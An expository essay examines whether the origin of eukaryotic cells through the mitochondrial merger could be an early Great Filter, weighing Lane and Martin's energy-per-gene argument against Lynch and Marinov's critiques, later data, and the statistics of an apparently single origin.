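# The Origin of Complex Cells as a Candidate for the Great Filter

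## Why do Lane and Martin think complex cells needed mitochondria?

Every living cell is either prokaryotic or eukaryotic. Prokaryotes, the bacteria and archaea, are usually very small and have no nucleus. Eukaryotes keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. They also have mitochondria, the compartments that make most of the cell's ATP, or descend from cells that had them. Animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells, and an amoeba is a single eukaryotic cell. All eukaryotes share a common ancestor.

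Cells power their activities with a molecule called ATP. Respiring cells make it using a charged membrane. Proteins in the membrane pass electrons from food to oxygen or another acceptor, and the energy released drives protons across the membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP. Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, note that this machinery is in the cell membrane of prokaryotes and in the inner mitochondrial membrane of eukaryotes.

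Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell, probably an archaeon. Biologists call such a lasting partnership endosymbiosis, and they call the evolution of the eukaryotic cell from prokaryotes eukaryogenesis. Life is perhaps four billion years old. In *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2011), the biochemist Nick Lane notes that microfossils three billion years old look much like modern prokaryotes, and places the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria 1.5 to 2 billion years ago. These dates are rough, but they imply that prokaryotes were the only life on Earth for at least half of life's history.

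That long wait is relevant to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the vast number of planets where life might have arisen and the absence of any visible civilisation but our own. The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a civilisation spreading through space. It is called early if it lies in our past and late if it lies ahead.

The eukaryotic cell can be an early Great Filter only if three claims are true: complex life requires cells like those of eukaryotes, such cells require a merger of simpler ones, and that merger is very improbable on any one planet, even over billions of years. Lane and William Martin, of Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, made the best-known case for the second claim in *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010). They ended the paper by extending their argument to complex life on other planets, reasoning that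 the constraint is one of energy and so not specific to Earth. If they are right, complex life elsewhere also had to wait for a merger, but that doesn't tell us how long a wait to expect.

### What a gene costs

Lane and Martin want to explain why no prokaryote has combined all the traits of eukaryotes, even though bacteria have evolved some version of almost every one: nucleus-like compartments, straight chromosomes, internal membranes, a moving internal skeleton, giant size, predation, and even other bacteria living inside them. They think the usual explanations would apply to bacteria too. If complexity arose because weak selection in small populations let surplus DNA pile up, small populations of bacteria should also have become complex. If the decisive advantage was swallowing other cells, bacteria had the same reason to evolve it repeatedly. Oxygen doesn't explain the difference either,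 since many bacteria breathe it, and gram for gram many respire faster than eukaryotes.

Their own answer is energy per gene, a cell's metabolic power divided by its number of genes. Copying DNA takes about 2% of a growing microbe's energy budget, so copying a genome ten times larger would still take only about 20% of the existing budget. Making proteins takes about 75%. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has some 4,400 proteins and uses an average of 0.017% of its energy budget on each. If it had ten times as many proteins and halved the energy it used on the old ones to make the new ones, each new protein would get about a twentieth of the energy an old one used to get. The cell would also be running on half its ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) and half its respiratory chain.

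Lane and Martin grant that a bacterium might have enough energy to make new regulatory proteins, since a cell needs only a few copies of each, but they think these proteins would have nothing to regulate. They add that eukaryotes make protein on a far larger scale. An *E. coli* cell has up to 13,000 ribosomes, while a human liver cell has 13 million on its internal membranes. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a liver cell is thousands of times larger than a bacterium and would need a great many ribosomes to fill that volume however few genes it had.

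### From 1,200-fold to 200,000-fold

Lane and Martin base their argument on measurements averaged over 55 samples of bacteria and 12 of protozoa, which are single-celled eukaryotes that feed on other organisms or their remains. The average bacterium weighs 2.6 picograms and uses 0.49 picowatts (a picowatt, pW, is a millionth of a millionth of a watt). The average protozoan weighs 40,100 picograms and uses 2,286 pW. The protozoan uses about a third as much power per gram, but it is about 15,000 times heavier, so it uses nearly 5,000 times as much power in total.

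Lane and Martin divide these figures by 5,000 genes for the bacterium and 20,000 for the protozoan. The bacterium has about 0.1 femtowatts (fW, a thousandth of a picowatt) per gene and the protozoan about 115 fW, a 1,200-fold gap. They then give the bacterium 20,000 genes with no extra power, which widens the gap to 4,600-fold. Next, they enlarge the bacterium to the size of a protozoan. Treating the cells as spheres with radii of 1 and 50 micrometres, they find that the surface-to-volume ratio falls 50-fold and divide the bacterium's power per gene by 50. The gap becomes 230,000-fold, which they round to 200,000.

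Lane and Martin conclude that a eukaryote could support a genome 200,000 times larger than a bacterium's at the same energy per gene, although the protozoan in their calculation has only four times as many genes as the bacterium.

The 2010 calculation is wrong to divide by 50. Doing so gives the enlarged bacterium a fiftieth of the small one's power, even though it has hundreds of times more membrane. The ratio of surface to volume measures how much membrane serves each unit of the cell's interior, but total power depends on total membrane. To match the 15,000-fold difference in mass, the bacterium's radius has to grow about 25-fold, so its surface grows 25 × 25 = 625-fold. If each patch of membrane still yields as much ATP as before, power rises to 0.49 × 625 = 306 pW. Over 20,000 genes, that is about 15 fW per gene, roughly an eighth of the protozoan's figure.

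Lane published the same calculation a year later. Lane wrote that the 625-fold increase in surface leaves "a mere 8-fold" deficit, and that this is surely not insurmountable. When the biologist Eugene Koonin, one of the paper's reviewers, asked where the 8 came from, Lane supplied the multiplication by 625. An 8-fold gap is also too small to support an argument by Lane and Martin's own standard. They warned that measurements of microbial mass and metabolism are so uncertain that differences of one or two orders of magnitude may mean nothing.

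Lane kept the large number but derived it differently. More membrane yields more ATP only if the cell fills it with respiratory proteins, and an enlarged bacterium cannot read a single genome 625 times faster than usual to make them. It would need about 625 genomes. If its interior is working cytoplasm rather than inert space, it would need about 15,000, one for each bacterium-sized volume. Power then rises 625-fold and the number of gene copies 15,000-fold, so the energy per gene copy falls about 25-fold. Multiplying this by the earlier 4,600 gives a gap of 115,000-fold.

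The large factor in the 2010 version came from misapplied geometry. In the 2011 version, nearly all of it comes from polyploidy, the possession of many copies of the whole genome. An 8-fold shortfall in power multiplied by 15,000 copies again gives about 115,000. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a large bacterium has to carry thousands of complete genomes, and that these copies limit it.

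### Why respiring membranes need genes close by

Lane and Martin explain the copies with an idea from the biochemist John Allen, called co-location for redox regulation. A respiring membrane holds 150 to 200 millivolts across about 5 nanometres, a field of some 30 million volts per metre, comparable to a bolt of lightning. Supplies of food and oxygen fluctuate, and so does demand for ATP. If the respiratory proteins fall out of balance with them, electrons leak and form free radicals, ATP runs short, and the cell may die within minutes. The cell can restore the balance by quickly making more of the right protein at the right patch of membrane. A gene beside the membrane can respond to conditions there, but a distant gene that serves hundreds of mitochondria at once cannot target the one that needs the protein.

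The evidence for mitochondria is fairly good. Those that make ATP by respiration always keep a small genome, which always codes for parts of the respiratory chain. Related organelles that have lost their genome have also lost the ability to make ATP this way. Respiration rates rise and fall with the amount of mitochondrial DNA in the cell. In mammals, the rate at which the cell reads one mitochondrial gene, ND5, limits how fast it assembles new respiratory complexes. Lane and Martin cite work in which a moderate oxygen shortage reduced that gene's activity within 30 minutes. A rival explanation for why mitochondria keep these genes is that some respiratory proteins repel water so strongly that a mitochondrion could hardly import them. Lane considers the two explanations compatible.

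The argument is less secure when extended from mitochondria to bacteria. Lane introduces this step with "presumably", and the evidence for it comes from two giant species. *Epulopiscium fishelsoni*, which lives in the guts of surgeonfish and grows to 0.6 millimetres, has up to 200,000 copies of its genome spaced along its cell membrane. *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, an even larger marine bacterium, has thousands in a thin layer of cytoplasm around a huge fluid-filled vacuole. In both species, the genomes are where the hypothesis requires them to be. But the genomes would also be there if giant bacteria had to make all kinds of proteins locally because they have no system for transporting proteins. Lane accepts that giant bacteria have this need too.

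Mitochondria avoid most of this energy demand because they have lost nearly all their genes. *Epulopiscium*, with 200,000 copies of a genome of 3.8 megabases (a megabase, Mb, is a million letters of DNA), maintains 760,000 Mb. A large amoeba with 200,000 mitochondrial genomes averaging 0.03 Mb maintains 6,000 Mb of mitochondrial DNA, less than a hundredth as much. Losing a gene altogether saves energy, but moving it to the nucleus saves little because the cell still has to make the protein.

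Lane estimated how much energy a host might save if the bacteria living inside it lost a small share of their genes. His example is a host the size of *Epulopiscium* containing 200,000 bacteria, each of which loses 5% of its 4,000 genes. If each bacterium would have made 1,000 copies of each protein, at 1,250 ATP per copy, the host saves 50 trillion ATP over a 24-hour life cycle. In principle, that is enough to make 800 micrometres of new protein filament every second, which could be used to build a moving internal skeleton. With a transport system built from such filaments, the host can supply its bacteria better, which allows them to lose more genes.

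In his review, Koonin asked Lane whether a bacterium could do the same on its own by putting its respiratory genes on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. Lane and Martin had answered in 2010 that no one has found such plasmids, and that a cell would have to spend energy on thousands of them, and on machinery to hold them in place, before it gained anything. Lane added a reason he considers stronger. A giant cell with one central genome and thousands of respiratory plasmids would have plenty of ATP but no way to move anything else around, so it would die before a transport system could evolve. Bacteria living inside a host cell avoid this problem because each starts as a complete bacterium that manages the cytoplasm around it, and loses genes only as the host's transport improves. Koonin thought this sensible, but it is an argument about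 what evolution could not do, and no experiment supports it.

### Two giant cells of equal mass

Lane and Martin also list figures for individual species. Two of these, *Thiomargarita* and the amoeba *Amoeba proteus*, make a good test because their cells have the same mass, a million picograms each. The last two rows below are calculated by dividing figures from the other rows.

| | *Thiomargarita* | *Amoeba proteus* | Ratio |
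|---|---|---|---|
| Power per cell | 500 pW | 10,000 pW | 20 |
| Distinct genes | 6,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 |
| Copies of the genome | 10,000 | 3 | |
| Power per gene copy | 0.008 fW | 222 fW | about 27,000 |
| Power per distinct gene | 83 fW | 667 fW | 8 |

The amoeba's lead is about 27,000-fold if every gene copy is counted, but 8-fold if each gene is counted once. The match with the 8-fold shortfall of the imaginary scaled-up bacterium is a coincidence, though a telling one. Even the 8-fold figure may overstate the amoeba's lead, since most of *Thiomargarita*'s mass is vacuole, which does no work. The bacterial figures are also uncertain. The number of genome copies comes from a personal communication, which is one reason *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* (Chiyomaru and Takemoto, 2020) left the species out of its analysis.

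The count of gene copies is also uneven, because it includes all 10,000 of the bacterium's genomes but none of the amoeba's mitochondrial genomes. Lane and Martin use a figure of 200,000 mitochondrial genomes for large amoebae. If each carries about thirty genes, the amoeba has about six million gene copies rather than 45,000, and its advantage in energy per gene copy drops from 27,000-fold to about 200-fold.

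The energy a cell uses to make protein depends on how much protein it makes, not on a fixed amount per genome copy. A eukaryote the same size as a giant bacterium has as much cytoplasm to fill, so the bacterium's extra copies need not be a heavy burden. Lane concedes that the two could easily have the same total DNA and total protein. He sees the difference in the variety of their DNA. A giant bacterium's ten thousand genomes have to stay identical because each does the same job in its own part of the cell, whereas DNA in a nucleus is free to change and take on new functions. He estimates that more than 99% of a large eukaryote's DNA is free in this sense, compared with less than 1% of a giant bacterium's. This is an interesting claim about what can evolve, but it is a good deal less stark than a 200,000-fold difference in energy.

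Koonin similarly argued that large cells need more energy per gene because they have more cell to build and maintain, so a high figure may result from size and be weak evidence of what made complexity possible. Lane changed his wording in response but kept the claim that bacteria stay small because growing would leave them with less energy per gene. He also calls the effect of mitochondria "permissive, not prescriptive". On his account, they removed a limit on complexity, and something else, chiefly the movement of large amounts of DNA from the mitochondria's bacterial ancestors into the host's chromosomes, drove early eukaryotes past it.

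Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez (2022), in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes*, split the hypothesis into two advantages that can be tested separately: more respiratory membrane, and a lopsided genome in which many tiny mitochondrial genomes support one large nuclear genome. By Lane's own calculations, the extra membrane provides about an 8-fold gain, so the lopsided genome must provide the rest. Whether it does is the main question in the later dispute over how much ATP genes require.

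### What would prove them wrong

Lane and Martin named four findings that would falsify their hypothesis. One is a bacterium that lives on ATP made at its cell membrane and has a single-copy genome of average eukaryotic size, which is thousands of megabases (Mb). Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez report that the largest prokaryotic genomes are about 16 Mb, while some free-living eukaryotes have genomes of only 8 to 13 Mb. Even a bacterium with a 100 Mb genome, far larger than any known, would not meet Lane and Martin's condition.

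A eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria would also count against Lane and Martin's argument. Biologists once believed that many simple single-celled organisms, called archezoa, fit this description, but closer study showed that they had all descended from cells with mitochondria. One known eukaryote, *Monocercomonoides*, has no trace of the organelle. Marinov and Lynch (2019) reject the energy argument in *Mitochondria, bioenergetics and the origins of eukaryotic complexity*, but they agree that the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had mitochondria and lost them.

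The other two findings that would refute the hypothesis concern giant prokaryotes. One is a giant bacterium that respires fast without extreme polyploidy. The other is giant prokaryotes with thousands of plasmids stationed at the membrane and devoted to respiration, since these would serve the same function as mitochondrial DNA without any merger. In 2010 Lane and Martin relied on *Epulopiscium* and *Thiomargarita*. They had no measured metabolic rate for *Epulopiscium*, so they used an amoeba's.

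## Do mitochondria give cells a decisive energy advantage?

Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist at Arizona State University, and his co-author Georgi Marinov think mitochondria do not give cells a decisive energy advantage. They consider a gene's share of the cell's energy budget a better measure than energy per gene. They estimated that share in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015), and in their 2017 paper on membranes they looked for signs that mitochondria had made cells more powerful. Lane and Martin rejected the challenge, and the argument was still going on in 2026.

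### A gene's share of the budget

Lynch and Marinov started from measurements of how much food cells consume at different growth rates. On a plot of food per hour against divisions per hour, consumption at zero growth is what a cell needs to stay alive, and the slope of the line is what it needs to build one new cell. After converting food into ATP, they estimated that building a cell of volume V, in cubic micrometres, takes 27 billion × V^0.97 ATP molecules, and maintaining it takes another 0.39 billion × V^0.88 per hour. Both exponents are close to 1, so energy needs rise almost in proportion to volume. Eukaryotes follow the same relationship as bacteria, over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes.

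They then added up the energy a cell needs to copy a single gene's DNA, transcribe it into RNA and make its protein. For each building block, they counted both the ATP a cell uses to make it and the ATP the cell could have made by burning the raw material instead.

Maintaining and expressing a gene takes more energy in a large cell, because the cell makes more copies of each protein. Eukaryotic genes also tend to be longer, and their DNA is wound around proteins that the cell has to make. But a cell's energy budget grows faster with size than the energy needed for each gene. Lynch and Marinov found that the number of protein copies per gene rises as V^0.66, where V is cell volume. A cell with a thousand times the volume of another therefore makes about 95 times as much of the average protein, on an energy budget about 800 times as large. The gene's share of the budget is roughly an eighth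 of its share in the smaller cell.

This share matters because it approximates a selective disadvantage. A useless gene that takes up a ten-thousandth of the energy budget slows reproduction by about a ten-thousandth. Ilker and Hinczewski (2018) derived this relation from a general model of growth in *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation*. Selection can reliably remove such a gene only from a population of more than about ten thousand, because chance outweighs so small a disadvantage in smaller populations. Large cells tend to live in smaller populations. On Lynch and Marinov's account, extra DNA takes up a smaller share of a large cell's energy budget and is harder for selection to remove, so the genomes of large cells can grow without any new source of energy.

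The difference that needs explaining is also smaller than the 200,000-fold figure suggests. In the 192 species that Chiyomaru and Takemoto compiled, the median eukaryote has 14,973 genes, about four times the median prokaryote's 3,935.

### Membranes, ATP synthase and ribosomes

In 2017, Lynch and Marinov found no jump in energy-making equipment between the largest bacteria and the smallest eukaryotes, as there should be if mitochondria had transformed the power of cells. The total outer surface area of a cell's mitochondria is about equal to the area of its cell membrane, and was at most five times that area in the species they examined. The folded inner membrane, which holds the ATP synthase, has 2.4 to 5.2 times the area of the outer one. For most cells, mitochondria therefore provide a few times more membrane for making ATP, in line with the 8-fold gain in Lane's own calculation.

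Lynch and Marinov also estimated how much membrane ATP synthase takes up. In five bacteria it occupies about 1.1% of the cell membrane on average. In yeast, mouse and human cells it would occupy 5 to 7% of the cell surface if it were all there instead of in the mitochondria. Lynch and Marinov see a smooth trend with cell size and plenty of spare room. There may be less room than they imply, because the respiratory proteins that charge the membrane take up about five times as much space as the synthase. Together, these proteins and the synthase would cover more than a third of a human cell's surface. Lynch and Marinov assume that proteins fill no more than half of any membrane, so a much larger cell would not have room for them all on its surface.

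The number of ribosomes rises with cell volume (V) as V^0.82, so a cell with ten times the volume has only about 6.6 times as many. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mitochondria allowed eukaryotes to make protein on a new scale. Growth rates also suggest that a shortage of surface does not hold bacteria back. If it did, large bacteria should build new material more slowly for their volume than small ones. They build it at about the same rate or slightly faster, while larger eukaryotes build it more slowly than smaller ones.

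Building mitochondria also takes energy. Lynch and Marinov estimate that the lipids in mitochondrial membranes take up about 15% of the energy a eukaryotic cell uses to grow, or about 5% if opportunity cost is excluded. They conclude that the move to internal membranes was at best a "zero-sum game".

### Supply, demand and missing numbers

Lane and Martin replied to the 2015 paper in *Mitochondria, complexity, and evolutionary deficit spending* (2016). They objected that energy per gene measures how much energy a cell has available for each gene, not how much ATP it uses on one. Chiyomaru and Takemoto trace the confusion to the 2010 paper, in which Lane and Martin described energy per gene as the energy needed to express a gene.

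The distinction is fair, but it doesn't save the argument by itself. Over a cell's lifetime, the amounts of ATP it makes and uses have to match. Supply matters separately only if eukaryotes have ATP to spare, and a larger cell has more to build, as Koonin argued. Lynch and Marinov (2018), in *Response to Martin and colleagues*, compare using energy per gene to rating a car's fuel economy by dividing the size of its tank by the number of its parts.

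That response answered criticism of their data. In *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2018), Gerlitz, Knopp and colleagues, including Martin, had checked 80 of the 246 published values behind the 2017 paper and reported that 48 were missing from the cited source, wrong or impossible to reproduce. One was plainly a mistake, since the figure of 7,490,000 ribosomes for the single-celled *Tetrahymena pyriformis* came from an optical density of 7.49. Of the 26 points on the plot of ribosomes against cell volume, only seven passed the check, and only one of those was a prokaryote.

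Gerlitz and colleagues also ran a statistical test showing that prokaryotes and eukaryotes differ in the number of ribosomes per unit of volume. Two of their reviewers pointed out that this was not the claim at issue. If the number of ribosomes rises more slowly than cell volume, large cells will have fewer ribosomes per unit of volume even when every species follows the same trend. The test would be relevant only if Lynch and Marinov had said that the number of ribosomes rises in proportion to volume.

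Lynch and Marinov replied that the sources for most of the missing cell volumes were in other tables of the same paper, and that they had published a correction three months earlier. This explains the missing volumes but not a misread optical density. The correction changed the exponent for ribosomes from 0.79 to 0.82, which does not affect the argument. Gerlitz and colleagues were right about the standard of documentation, but they did not show a jump at the boundary between prokaryotes and eukaryotes, and they accepted that both generate the same amount of energy per unit of volume.

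### More species and a larger bacterium

Chiyomaru and Takemoto repeated Lane and Martin's comparison with their own data on 36 eukaryotes and 156 prokaryotes, because the original dataset was unavailable. The median eukaryote had 52 times as much power per gene as the median prokaryote. But in a regression that accounted for cell mass, power per gene did not significantly help distinguish eukaryotes from prokaryotes (p = 0.71), and correcting for shared ancestry did not change this. Some large bacteria, such as *Thioploca*, match eukaryotes of similar mass in power per gene.

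Lane and Martin could object that controlling for mass hides the effect, since they think mitochondria allowed cells to become large. Even so, if some bacteria already have as much power per gene as eukaryotes, a shortage of power per gene can't be keeping those bacteria simple. The correction for ancestry is weaker evidence because it included only 17 eukaryotes.

Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez (2022) modelled when a growing prokaryote would run out of surface for respiration, how much energy it would have to put into DNA, and how much energy respiring symbionts would use and save. They found that cells of 1 to 1,000 cubic micrometres had enough surface. For genomes of 1 to 10 Mb, the eukaryotic arrangement of one large nuclear genome and many small mitochondrial ones used only slightly less energy. The earliest eukaryotes probably fell within both ranges. Larger or faster-dividing prokaryotes,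 however, would run short of respiratory membrane and have to divide more slowly. They conclude that the first eukaryotes could have evolved without mitochondria, but that their later diversification depended on them.

This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, and it fits the crowded surface of a human cell in Lynch and Marinov's figures. It would also mean that the merger that produced mitochondria was needed for large, fast-growing cells, which may well include animal cells, but not for the first steps towards complexity.

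In the same year, Jean-Marie Volland and colleagues described *Thiomargarita magnifica*, a bacterium from Caribbean mangroves whose cells average more than 9 millimetres in length. It has more than half a million copies of a genome of about 12 Mb and does not use plasmids devoted to respiration. Lane and Martin's hypothesis predicts this extreme polyploidy, and they said that a giant bacterium without it would refute them.

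Its internal structure is less convenient for them. The bacterium keeps its DNA and ribosomes in small compartments, and the membranes around these compartments contain ATP synthase. It therefore has energy-making membranes inside its cell, with genes beside them, without having taken in another organism. But the genomes in these compartments have not shrunk as mitochondrial genomes did.

### The dispute over 23.5 ATP

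Martin (2025) reopened the argument in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* by disputing the energy estimates themselves. Lynch and Marinov had counted 23.5 ATP for each amino acid in a cell's proteins. Martin traced this figure to a method that two other biologists devised in 1998 for genes on plasmids. Nearly all of it is opportunity cost, the ATP a cell could have made by burning the raw material for the amino acid instead. Martin argues that a cell can't burn this material and still have the amino acids it needs to grow, just as one can't build a house with the ashes of wood already burnt for heat.

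To estimate how much ATP cells use directly to make proteins, Martin relies on calculations that the microbiologist Adriaan Stouthamer published in 1973. *E. coli* gains ATP when it makes several of the most common amino acids from glucose. Weighted by how often the cell uses each one, the average amino acid takes only 0.28 ATP to make. Joining it to a protein takes another 4 ATP, which nobody disputes. Martin calculated that at 23.5 ATP per amino acid, *E. coli* would have to get about 96 ATP from each molecule of glucose, when the real maximum is below 30.

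Lynch replied in December 2025 with *Energetics and evolution*. In the passages that Martin quotes, Lynch puts the direct cost of an amino acid at about 6 ATP and the total, including opportunity cost, at about 30. To estimate how an evolved addition to a cell, which he calls an "embellishment", affects the time the cell takes to divide, he divides the addition's total cost by the lifetime cost of the cell. He notes that other scientists count costs the same way. The 2017 paper had given the same rationale, that opportunity cost belongs in an evolutionary account and direct cost is the right figure for how much ATP a cell uses.

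In response, Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, used Lynch's method to estimate the ATP needed to build a whole *E. coli* cell. The result was about 40 billion ATP, or 44 billion with maintenance. Laboratory cultures yield about 16 grams of dry cells per mole of ATP, or about 10 billion ATP per division. Because the estimate is four times the supply, Martin concludes that Lynch's cells would need an impossible 120 ATP per glucose.

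However, the two totals measure different things. Lynch's total of 44 billion ATP is roughly the energy value of all the glucose the cell takes in, whether it burns the glucose or builds with it, so no molecule has to yield 120 ATP. The 10 billion is only the ATP the cell actually makes. An *E. coli* cell has a dry weight of 0.28 picograms, roughly half of it carbon, and supplying that carbon takes about 1.2 billion molecules of glucose. If the cell had burnt them at 26.6 ATP each, Martin's own figure for the maximum yield, it would have made about 31 billion ATP. Adding the 10 billion gives 41 billion, close to Lynch's total.

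In 2017, Lynch and Marinov also examined whether ATP synthase could make ATP fast enough to build a cell. They first estimated that only about 15% of the energy that goes into building a cell comes from splitting ATP, and reduced their figures accordingly. Each ATP synthase complex in *E. coli* would then need to make 221 ATP per second, close to the measured bacterial average of 195. The figure for *Bacillus subtilis* was 2,109, far above that average.

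Martin is right that "30 ATP per amino acid" is misleading if it is read as ATP a cell has to produce. But he accepts that the method can approximate the energy burden of a small addition such as a plasmid. Lynch and Marinov set out to estimate the burden of one extra gene, which is a small addition of this kind.

Even if Martin is right and the energy estimates are too high, an error of the same factor for every amino acid would apply equally to the protein of every gene, in bacteria and amoebae alike. It would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so a gene's share would still shrink as cells get larger. In practice, the error is close to uniform. With the undisputed 4 ATP included, 23.5 ATP per amino acid overstates the energy needed to make protein about 6.4-fold in *E. coli* and about 6.6-fold in a mammal, which gets many of its amino acids from food.

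The choice of method does affect some parts of the budget. The table below converts Martin's totals for one *E. coli* cell, excluding maintenance, into shares.

| | Direct cost (billion ATP) | Share | With opportunity cost (billion ATP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 3.42 | 59% | 22.5 | 57% |
| RNA | 0.96 | 17% | 2.9 | 7% |
| DNA | 0.18 | 3% | 1.06 | 3% |
| Lipid | 0.023 | 0.4% | 8.6 | 22% |
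| Polysaccharide | 0.34 | 6% | 3.8 | 10% |
| Import | 0.87 | 15% | 0.87 | 2% |
| Total | 5.8 | | 39.7 | |

The shares of protein and DNA hardly change, and protein accounts for the largest part of the energy a gene requires. The share of lipid changes about 50-fold. Martin's criticism therefore substantially weakens the claim that mitochondrial membranes require a lot of energy, because that claim depends on how much energy one assigns to lipids. It barely weakens the claim that genes require relatively little energy in large cells. It doesn't affect the counts of ribosomes and ATP synthase, or Chiyomaru and Takemoto's result, which is based on metabolic rates.

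### What the first mitochondria could have added

Martin's 2025 paper also gives a new estimate of what a host cell would have gained from the merger. He assumes that the host was a methanogen, an archaeon that lives by turning hydrogen and carbon dioxide into methane. He also assumes that it was an autotroph, meaning that it built its organic molecules from carbon dioxide. Such a cell has to make all its amino acids. The host could take amino acids from its surroundings instead if its bacterial partner passed on genes for importing them.

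Martin estimates that a methanogen supplied with ammonium uses 43.4 millimoles of ATP to make the protein in each gram of cells. If it imports amino acids, it needs only 19.1 millimoles to join them together. The host saves 24.3 millimoles, more than enough to make a second cell's worth of protein from imported amino acids. A host that had to get its nitrogen from nitrogen gas would save 74.4 millimoles, enough for nearly four. Martin describes the basic gain as a doubling of the host's available ATP. He thinks the host could have used this ATP to try out new proteins, which he now regards as central to the energy argument.

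A doubling is a hundred thousand times smaller than a 200,000-fold advantage, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The older, larger figure compares modern cells, and the newer one describes the start of the partnership. A doubling is also well within the range by which bacteria's energy needs vary with diet. By Stouthamer's figures, building a gram of *E. coli* takes 31.5 millimoles of ATP on a rich medium and 99.5 on acetate, a threefold difference. If a twofold saving were enough to make complex cells possible, many bacteria would have met that condition repeatedly.

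The gain also depends on how the host got its energy. Martin says that a host already living on organic food, especially one that fermented amino acids, would have got little energetic benefit from a mitochondrion. He criticises Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez for modelling a host and symbiont that both respire glucose, because two such cells would compete for the same food. Of the archaea that biologists had cultured by 2025, those closest to eukaryotes ferment amino acids. But Martin cites a recent reconstruction of their family tree that favours an ancestor living on hydrogen, so the hydrogen-dependent host he proposes is a serious possibility, though not an established fact.

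Even with the right host, the saving comes from acquiring genes for importing and using organic food, and prokaryotes can acquire genes without merging. Martin himself gives the example of halophiles, salt-loving archaea descended from methanogens that took up many bacterial genes and switched from hydrogen to organic food and oxygen. They made much the same energetic transition as his proposed host but gained no organelle and stayed prokaryotes. Many carry more than 20 copies of their genome, and Martin suggests they may have used the spare ATP for these extra copies.

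## Does a single origin show that the step is improbable?

Large, fast-growing cells may well need mitochondria, but this doesn't show that the merger that produced them is rare, just as the need of life like ours for liquid water doesn't show that water is scarce. The main evidence that the merger is rare is that it seems to have happened only once on Earth. Biologists call a trait that appears to have evolved only once an evolutionary singularity.

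### The evidence for one origin

Biologists know of no living eukaryote whose ancestors lacked mitochondria. The last serious candidates were the Preaxostyla, a group of single-celled organisms that live with little or no oxygen. In *Genetic Evidence for a Mitochondriate Ancestry in the 'Amitochondriate' Flagellate Trimastix pyriformis*, Hampl, Silberman and colleagues (2008) sampled the active genes of one member and found 19 proteins that in other eukaryotes typically work in mitochondria or in organelles descended from them. *Monocercomonoides* belongs to the same group, which is good evidence that its ancestors had mitochondria and later lost them.

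The common ancestor of living eukaryotes was already a complex cell. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, traced about 7,800 to 12,900 protein families back to it, depending on how widespread among eukaryotes a family had to be to count. The ancestor had mitochondria that used oxygen, compartments for digesting food and motor proteins for moving cargo. No known lineage branched off while this complexity was still evolving.

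Koonin, reviewing Lane's 2011 paper, had no doubt that all living eukaryotes share an ancestor but was "not at all convinced" by the argument that their origin was a unique event. A common ancestor shows that only one lineage has survived, but others may have arisen and died out.

Lane and Martin also have reasons for expecting the merger to be difficult. Prokaryotes don't normally swallow other cells, so the bacterium had to get inside its host some other way. The partners also had to suit each other; in Martin's theory, the host lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off. They then had to stay together long enough for the bacterium to become an organelle. Lane thinks the new cells mutated quickly and pooled their traits through an early form of sex, which would explain why no intermediate forms survive. These obstacles are plausible, but we can't tell from them whether the merger would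 typically take a hundred million years or a trillion.

### One cell in 10^40

Martin quantified the rarity in his 2026 reply to Lynch. About 10^40 prokaryotic cells have ever lived on Earth. Only one became the ancestor of all mitochondria, and only one became its host. If complexity and mitochondria were unrelated, as he takes Lynch to believe, eukaryotes would be the product of two independent events, each with odds of one in 10^40. He multiplies these odds to get one in 10^80, and notes that 10^80 is roughly the number of protons in the universe.

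But the chance that the step happens on a planet depends on the number of cells as well as the chance per cell. If each cell has a chance of one in 10^40 and there are 10^40 cells, the expected number of successes is one, and the step would happen at least once on about 63% of planets with a history like Earth's. That would make it far too common to be the Great Filter.

The figure of 10^80 has the same flaw. In a weekly lottery with ten million tickets and exactly one winner each week, the chance that two particular tickets win in successive weeks is one in 10^14, yet some pair of tickets wins every two weeks. Even if complexity came first, the two events need not have been independent, because a cell that had already evolved a way to swallow others would have been more likely to acquire a bacterium.

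A single origin is good evidence that the step isn't very easy, but only weak evidence that it is extremely improbable. Suppose eukaryotes arise independently an average of λ times in a history like Earth's, and every origin leaves living descendants. We are eukaryotes, so we can only find ourselves on a planet with at least one origin. On such planets, the chance of exactly one is λ/(e^λ − 1). This is about 3% if the average is five, 58% if it is one, and almost 100% if it is one in a million. A single origin therefore favours an average of one in a million over an average of one by a factor of less than two, and whether the step could be the Great Filter depends on which is closer to the truth.

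The assumption that every origin leaves living descendants is also doubtful. If only one origin in ten does, a step that happens ten times per planet leaves one surviving lineage on average, the same as a step that happens once and always leaves descendants.

### How a repeatable step could look unique

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, describe three ways a fairly probable step could appear to have happened only once.

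The simplest alternative explanation is that other lineages also made the step but died out. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared traits that seem to have evolved once with traits that evolved repeatedly. The apparent singularities were significantly more likely to date from before 540 million years ago, as expected if evidence of repeated evolution is lost over time. He also examined groups that had recently and independently evolved the same trait, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use in hunting. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75% contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish.

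The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had tried to guard against this error in 1986. They required a candidate for a unique step to depend on many genes, reasoning that a lineage that lost such a trait would keep some trace of it. This requirement doesn't help if the whole lineage goes extinct.

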